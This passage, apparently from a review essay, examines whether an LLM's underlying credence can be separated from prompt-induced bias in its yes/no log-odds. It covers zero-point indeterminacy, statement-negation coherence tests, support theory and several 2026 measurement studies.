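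Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, allow each prompt to have a slope. They gave seven model judges an original prompt and versions with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. For a judge that rates answers on a scale, the log-odds that prompt $p$ gives answer $j$ a rating of at least $k$ are

$$\alpha_p\left(\theta_j - \beta_{pk}\right)$$

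Here $\theta_j$ is the quality of the answer, which is the same for every prompt, while the slope $\alpha_p$ and the thresholds $\beta_{pk}$ depend on the prompt. With $\alpha_p = 2$ and a threshold of −0.5, this gives $2\theta_j + 1$, which combines a slope with an offset. If all the slopes were equal, changing the prompt would shift every answer's log-odds for a given rating by the same amount. Choi and colleagues rejected a simpler model with equal slopes as too restrictive, but they made that choice in advance and did not base it on a finding. Their model also has no term for the effect of a particular prompt on a particular answer, so any such effect ends up in the noise.

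Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, divides the variation in scores among items, raters, prompts and their combinations. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) distinguishes a prompt's severity, which raises or lowers all scores, from the prompt-by-response interaction, which the paper describes as how far prompts reorder the responses. A prompt that only stretched or compressed the scores would also add to this interaction, without reordering anything. Running the same prompt again can't reveal the interaction, because it is identical each time. Kishore's data are simulated, so they illustrate the method but provide no estimate for a real model.

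*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the method to real results. On 200 MMLU questions with four prompt wordings, the terms involving the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance, or 6.1% in a version fitted in log-odds of a correct answer. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the wordings. But the prompt's share of the variance depended heavily on which wordings were included. Messing excluded a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and counting its cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

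The 2.7% is a share of the variance of the benchmark's average score, so it is a poor guide to the size of the item-by-prompt interaction. Averaging divides the variance of the prompt effect by the number of prompts (4), but divides the variance of the interaction by the number of item-prompt combinations (800). An interaction with 50 times the variance of the prompt effect would therefore contribute only a quarter as much to the variance of the average.

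By contrast, *Brittlebench* (2026) attributes nearly half of the variance in performance to rewordings that preserve meaning, according to Messing. Its analysis treats each changed prompt as belonging to one item, so this figure combines effects shared by all items with effects specific to each item. The analysis also measures performance by correctness, so even a constant push towards one label could contribute to the item-specific part.

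No study appears to have published the residuals that remain after fitting one effect per prompt and one per item to label log-odds. The nearest substitute is Laubrock's standard deviations, which come from changing a single sentence in the prompt. The missing experiment would take little computation. Ahmad and colleagues' judge already computed the logits for "Yes" and "No" on 400 answers under four prompts, and saving those 3,200 numbers would have been enough to calculate the residuals.

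## Whether the bias can be separated from an underlying credence

If every residual in that experiment were zero, the prompt's effect would be a constant offset, but we still could not infer the model's credence in any particular statement from the scores.

Take two statements that score 2.0 and 0.5 under one prompt, and 1.0 and −0.5 under another. The additive model fits these scores exactly. If the two prompts have offsets of 0.5 and −0.5, the statements' own log-odds are 1.5 and 0, which correspond to credences of 0.82 and 0.50. If the offsets are 1.5 and 0.5, the statements' log-odds are 0.5 and −1.0, and the credences are 0.62 and 0.27. Both accounts reproduce all four scores. In general, for any number $k$,

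$$s(x,C) = \left[t(x) + k\right] + \left[b(C) - k\right]$$

The scores therefore determine only the differences between statements and between prompts. The first statement is 1.5 above the second, and the first prompt adds 1.0 more than the second. Testing more statements or prompts doesn't help, because we can add the same $k$ to every new statement's value and subtract it from every new prompt's offset. To get a credence, we also need a zero point, the score that corresponds to a credence of 50%. Using the raw score directly is one choice of zero point, which assumes that the prompt has no offset.

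The unit of the scale raises a similar problem. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, discuss it in terms of temperature, a user-chosen setting that divides every logit before the softmax. A log-odds of 1.5 at temperature 1 (a probability of 0.82) becomes 0.75 at temperature 2 (0.68) and 3.0 at temperature 0.5 (0.95). Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1 is a non-arbitrary choice because developers typically use it in training. There is no similar reason to treat any particular prompt as having no offset.

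### Four zero points

Correction methods that don't use labels set $k$ by assuming that some quantity should be equal across the possible answers, such as the model's score on "N/A" or its average score over a batch. Methods that learn from labels set $k$ so that the model's answers best match those labels.

For an invented tweet with log-odds of 1.5 in favour of "hateful", the table shows what each zero point would imply about the model's credence. The two rows for random words use GPT-J's readings of 0.50 and 0.95 from Fei and colleagues, and the other offsets are made up.

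| Zero point | Offset | Corrected log-odds | Credence that the tweet is hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference on "N/A" | −0.2 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Indifference on random English words | 0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Best fit to correct labels | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Balanced batch average | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Indifference on random words from the tweets | 2.94 | −1.44 | 0.19 |

The model's output is the same in every row, but under one interpretation the model is fairly confident that the tweet is hateful, and under another it is fairly confident that the tweet is not hateful.

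The assumption of indifference on "N/A" may not hold either, because a judge who knows nothing about a tweet need not give it a 50% chance of being hateful. If one tweet in fifty is hateful, the right credence before reading it is 0.02, a log-odds of −3.9. If "N/A" stands for that state of ignorance, its score should correspond to a log-odds of −3.9 instead of zero. The tweet in the first row scores 1.7 above "N/A", so the credence that it is hateful would then be 0.10 instead of 0.85.

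If bias is measured from the batch average, a model's high underlying credence that most tweets in a batch are hateful would count as bias, whether or not most of them are.

Fitting an offset to correct labels finds the one that makes the model most accurate, which may not be the one that recovers its beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate the difference with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone who reverses every tip will predict well using only the uncle's advice, but those predictions won't be the uncle's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann were criticizing probes, which are small models trained to read beliefs off a language model's internal states, but the point applies equally to an offset fitted to labels.

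Labels can be defended, though. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) argues that attributing beliefs to a model is worthwhile only if true beliefs help to explain its success. As with a speaker of an unknown language, an interpreter has to start by assuming that the model is right about obvious matters. One could then fit the zero point on easy, settled statements and apply it to disputed ones. This works only if the offset is the same for both kinds of statement, so the defence assumes the constant-offset hypothesis and can't be used to test it.

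### Whether domain words are bias or evidence

GPT-J's scores for random tweet words and random English words differ by 2.94. No choice of $k$ can remove this gap, because both inputs use the same prompt and $k$ shifts their scores equally. Either the tweets' vocabulary distorts the model's answer, or that vocabulary is evidence that the tweets are hateful.

One argument for distortion is that the dataset's two classes are nearly balanced, so someone who knew only that some words came from these tweets should put the chance of "hate" near 50%, far below GPT-J's figure. Another is that the probe's jumbled words express no hatred of anyone. The gap also almost disappeared when Fei and colleagues renamed the labels "X" and "Y", even though renaming the labels shouldn't change the evidence that a tweet is hateful.

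To explain the effect, they imagine a model deciding from medical descriptions whether patients are "sick" or "healthy". The model leans towards "sick" because people mostly write such descriptions about the ill. But this example also supports the opposite view, because if most people with medical notes are ill, having a medical note is evidence of illness, and a doctor would be right to take it into account.

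The same may be true of the tweets. GPT-J learned from ordinary text, in which most messages with this vocabulary may well be hateful. People who build test sets often include hard cases that look hateful but aren't, which Fei and colleagues mention as a possible source of the bias. This selection makes hateful tweets rarer in the dataset than among similar messages elsewhere, and the prompt doesn't mention it. The result with renamed labels is also weaker than it looks. The prompts contained no task instructions, so with "X" and "Y" as labels they no longer mentioned hate at all. The lean may have vanished because the model was no longer classifying tweets by whether they were hateful.

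The two sides compare the model with different populations. Half the tweets in this dataset are hateful, so subtracting the model's lean is right when the goal is to label them. When the goal is to find the model's credence given its prompt, the relevant figure is the share of hateful messages among all messages with similar wording. If that share is about 95%, GPT-J's reading needs no correction.

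An experiment could help to decide whether the bias comes from a reasonable estimate about such messages or from a bare association with the word "hate". The prompt would include an added sentence saying that half the tweets are hateful and the rest only look hateful. A bias that came from an estimate should then mostly disappear, whereas one that came from the association should remain. However, a remaining bias would be hard to interpret, because the model might just make poor use of the added sentence, as Laubrock's base models did when the prompt stated the share of AI-written texts.

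Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling something inside a model a belief, and the standards support different answers here. *Accuracy* supports removing the lean, at least on this dataset. *Uniformity* requires the same method of reading beliefs in every domain, which counts against a zero point that moves by 2.94 between tweets and other text. *Use* requires that the model rely on the belief in producing its output, so it matters whether the lean also affects other answers, such as advice on how to reply to the tweet. *Coherence* offers a way to find the zero point without choosing a population.

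### A statement and its negation

Suppose a model's credences in a statement $A$ and in its negation sum to one. Their log-odds are then opposites, $L$ and $-L$. If the prompt pushes both answers towards "yes" by the same amount, the two scores are

$$s(A,C) = L + b(C), \qquad s(\neg A,C) = -L + b(C)$$

The offset is half the sum of the model's log-odds of "yes" for a statement and for its negation, and the log-odds of the credence is half their difference. If the model's log-odds of "yes" are 1.4 for "the bridge is safe" and −0.4 for "the bridge is not safe", the offset is 0.5 and the credence has log-odds of 0.9, which is a probability of 0.71. The raw probabilities of "yes" were 0.80 and 0.40, which sum to 1.20 instead of 1.

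This procedure removes the indeterminacy because adding $k$ to the log-odds of both credences would stop them from being opposites unless $k$ were zero. It needs no neutral probe, balanced batch or correct labels. It also provides a test, because a constant push should give every statement paired with its negation the same half-sum under a given prompt. If the half-sum were 0.5 for the bridge and −0.3 for a statement about the weather, at least one assumption would be false.

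Like the earlier tests, this one has to use log-odds. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests a related rule of probability on recent models, excludes items with probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9 because coherence would hold trivially near 0 or 1. If a model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.99 to a statement and 0.02 to its negation, the two add up to only 0.01 more than one, but half the sum of their log-odds is 0.35.

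Even if the half-sum were constant, three possibilities would remain. The first is that the prompt scales the log-odds as well as shifting them. If it doubled every log-odds before adding 0.5, the half-sum would still be 0.5, but the recovered log-odds would be twice the true ones.

Another possibility is that the word "not" has its own effect. Suppose the prompt pushes plain statements towards "yes" by 0.8 and negated ones by only 0.2. A credence with log-odds of 0.6 would then give scores of 1.4 and −0.4, the same as in the bridge example. The method would give a credence of 0.71 instead of the correct 0.65, and its log-odds would be 0.3 too high for every statement.

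The third possibility is that the recovered quantity isn't a credence in the statement. Half the difference between the two scores changes sign when the statements swap places, so it yields two probabilities that sum to one whatever the scores are. Levinstein and Herrmann note that the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its negation also sum to one. They trained probes on the internal states of LLaMA 30B, a 2023 model from Meta, rewarding them for confident answers that summed to one for a statement and its negation. At the last layer, the probes gave an average of 0.97 to statements without a negation and 0.04 to those with one, although only about half of each kind were true. Their accuracy was 55%. The probes had apparently learned to detect the word "not", which was enough to produce confident answers that summed to one.

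### How models treat complements

Li, He and Li (2026) ran the most detailed test of complements in *Beyond Calibration*. They used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. Some items asked how one sentence relates to another (entailment, neutral or contradiction), and others asked what a medical abstract supports. For each label, they asked whether it was true that the label applied and whether it was true that it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions.

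They put these questions to two systems. Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe, returns a probability instead of text. They obtained probabilities from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B both from the first word of its answer and by asking it to write the probabilities out.

| | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum minus 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
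| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

If credences are coherent and there is a constant positive push $b$ towards "yes", no pair can get "no" twice, because at least one of $L + b$ and $-L + b$ must be above zero. Qwen's written probabilities lean towards "yes" on average on both datasets, but in 10 pairs both probabilities favoured "no", so the two assumptions can't both be true for this readout. The evidence against them is weaker for the first-word readout, where 196 of the 200 inconsistent pairs got "no" twice, as a constant push towards "no" would predict.

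Jev's inconsistencies are smaller, but they also conflict with a constant push. Because exactly one label applies, coherent answers must average 1/3 for "the label is X" and 2/3 for "the label is either Y or Z". Jev averaged 0.380 on the first kind of question and 0.624 on the second. A constant push can't raise one average and lower the other. The size of the push also seemed to depend on confidence. In log-odds, the average distance of the sum from zero fell from 0.64 for Jev's least confident answers to 0.24 for its most confident, where a constant push would have kept it the same. (These figures pool two datasets with different instructions, which may explain part of the drop.)

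Qwen's two readouts lean in opposite directions. A constant offset could still explain this, since the two prompts ask for different kinds of answer and could have different offsets. If the complement method works, removing each offset should leave the same credence for each statement under both readouts. Li, He and Li published the raw answers, so anyone could check this.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, looks far more coherent in Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. The model estimated Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's chances of winning certain states in the 2020 election, in 553 sessions matched to human participants by age, sex, education and home state. The sum of its two estimates for a state differed from one by 0.00004 on average, compared with 0.248 for the human participants.

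This result is weak evidence about prompt bias, because GPT-5 wrote its estimates as whole numbers and had its seven most recent answers in context. The six questions about single states came first, so its estimate for the first candidate was still in context when it gave its estimate for the second. It could have subtracted the first estimate from 100 to get the second. It was less consistent on questions where subtraction would not help. In 18.8% of its judgements about two events both happening, it rated the combination as more likely than one of the events alone.

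Exact coherence seems very rare when each question is asked separately. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checked sets of related probabilities against a list of constraints. For every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of the sets met all the constraints, but most sets needed only modest adjustments to become coherent.

That suggests replacing incoherent answers with the nearest coherent ones. For the bridge, the measure of "nearest" hardly matters. Working in log-odds gives 0.71, the same as the complement method, and changing both probabilities by the same amount gives 0.70. Dividing each by their sum, another common repair, gives 0.67. The choice matters much more when the answers are further from coherent. Qwen's first-word readout gave an average of 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment". If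 we treat these averages as a single pair, the three methods give entailment a credence of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.21, respectively. When answers are incoherent, the recovered credence therefore depends partly on the method used to recover it.

### Descriptions and events

Human judgement provides a further warning about the complement test. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed *support theory*, in which people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description $A$ has a level of support $\sigma(A)$, and the judged probability of $A$ as opposed to $B$ is

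$$P(A,B) = \frac{\sigma(A)}{\sigma(A) + \sigma(B)}$$

Listing the ways something could happen can increase its support. Suppose a car won't start, and "a flat battery" has support 2 and "some other cause" has support 3. The judged probability of a flat battery is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.40. If the alternative is instead described as "a fuel problem, an ignition fault or some other cause", its support might rise to 4.5, and the judged probability of a flat battery would fall to 2/(2 + 4.5) ≈ 0.31.

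In both cases, the probabilities of a flat battery and of the alternative sum to one, because swapping $A$ and $B$ only changes which support is the numerator. Someone who judged this way would have an offset of exactly zero on the complement test, even though their credence depended on the wording. The test can therefore detect a bias towards "yes", but it can miss a dependence on how the question describes the event.

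People don't always meet even this condition, as the average miss of 0.248 in the election study shows. The two systems in *Beyond Calibration* don't follow support theory closely either. The theory predicts that separate judgements of three exclusive possibilities will sum to more than one. Jev's summed to 1.14 on average, but those from Qwen's first-word readout summed to 0.71. Both systems also gave "either Y or Z" a lower probability than "not X", although the two phrases describe the same event and the theory predicts a higher probability for "either Y or Z".

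### Credences when the interaction is large

If the prompt's effect differs a lot between inputs, even the best choice of zero point won't recover the credence from a single prompt. Suppose four wordings with the same information give a statement log-odds of 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.4 (probabilities from 0.88 to 0.40), and shift other statements by different amounts. There are at least four views of what the model believes in this case.

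One interpretation is that the model has a single credence and each prompt adds error to it. Averaging the four log-odds gives 0.8, or a credence of 0.69, much as a psychologist averages the answers to several similar questions. Also asking about the negation under every prompt would cancel any bias towards "yes".

Averaging removes only errors that cancel, and whether they cancel depends on which prompts the experimenter chose. A fifth wording that scored −3.2 would bring the average down to zero. Keeling and Street consider combining answers across wordings, but object that we would need an independent reason to expect the result to reflect a credence. A random sample of prompts would help if there were an agreed population to sample from. A company that uses a model with a known mix of prompts has such a population, but the average then describes the model's behaviour in that service.

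A second view is that the model has a range of credences, here 0.40 to 0.88, instead of a single one. Some philosophers describe people with incomplete evidence this way. The advantage is that if the model ranks statement A above statement B under every prompt, one can say that it is more confident of A without settling on a number for either.

However, the range can only grow as people try more prompts. The fifth wording would extend it down to 0.04, and with enough odd prompts it might cover nearly every value from 0 to 1. The range also differs from a person's lack of an exact credence, which may be due to thin evidence, because the model gives an exact number every time and the spread comes from the wording.

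The third view is that a credence exists only relative to a prompt. *Are language models rational?* (2024) comes close to this by defining a model's credence in a statement as the total probability of all the answers that assent to it. On this definition, a prompt that makes "yes" more likely raises the credence itself, so there is no bias to separate from it. Levinstein and Herrmann give a reason to take this view seriously. A model can base its answer on anything the prompt includes or omits, so even a clever prompt can't reveal a credence that is independent of the prompt. They compare this to a dispute over framing effects, in which economists have suggested that people who answer differently when a question is reworded may be drawing reasonable inferences from the wording.

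Some prompts plausibly change the model's credence. For example, a sentence stating that 80% of the texts are AI-written ought to change it. A change in credence is much less plausible for an extra line break or a different order of the same examples, which normally carry no information about the statement. Herrmann and Levinstein accordingly require that a belief stay the same when someone rephrases the sentence without changing its meaning.

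One compromise is to treat one context as standard. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's *default belief* as the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, based on five sampled answers to each question. This suits the paper's purpose of detecting when a model playing a character contradicts its usual answers. But the definition treats the assistant prompt as unbiased, so it can't reveal a bias in that prompt.

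Keeling and Street don't go as far as the last view, which is that there is no credence to recover. They hold that researchers who attribute confidence to models mean it literally, and that models plausibly have such credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. But they think current methods may fail to measure them. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" leaves out answers such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also express a degree of confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". They add that the probabilities differ between "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and that relying on either question is arbitrary.

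A model whose answers change with the prompt may still have a stable belief, because the prompt might affect only the last steps between the belief and the answer. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a system trained to predict the next word could have beliefs, since keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text. They think researchers should settle the question empirically, by looking inside the model, but their own results show that this is hard. Probes trained on labelled statements got about 82% of a set of scientific facts right, but only 37% to 41% of the negated versions. Adding negated sentences from another subject to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

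Herrmann and Levinstein also treat coherence as a matter of degree, as it is for people. On that approach, the size of the interaction matters more than whether it is exactly zero. If changing the prompt typically moves a credence with log-odds of 0.9 by 0.2 more or less than it moves other statements, the credence stays between about 0.67 and 0.75, and calling it a credence is reasonable. If the typical difference is 3, close to the largest standard deviation Laubrock found in a model trained as an assistant, the range is 0.11 to 0.98, and the number depends more on the prompt than on any belief.
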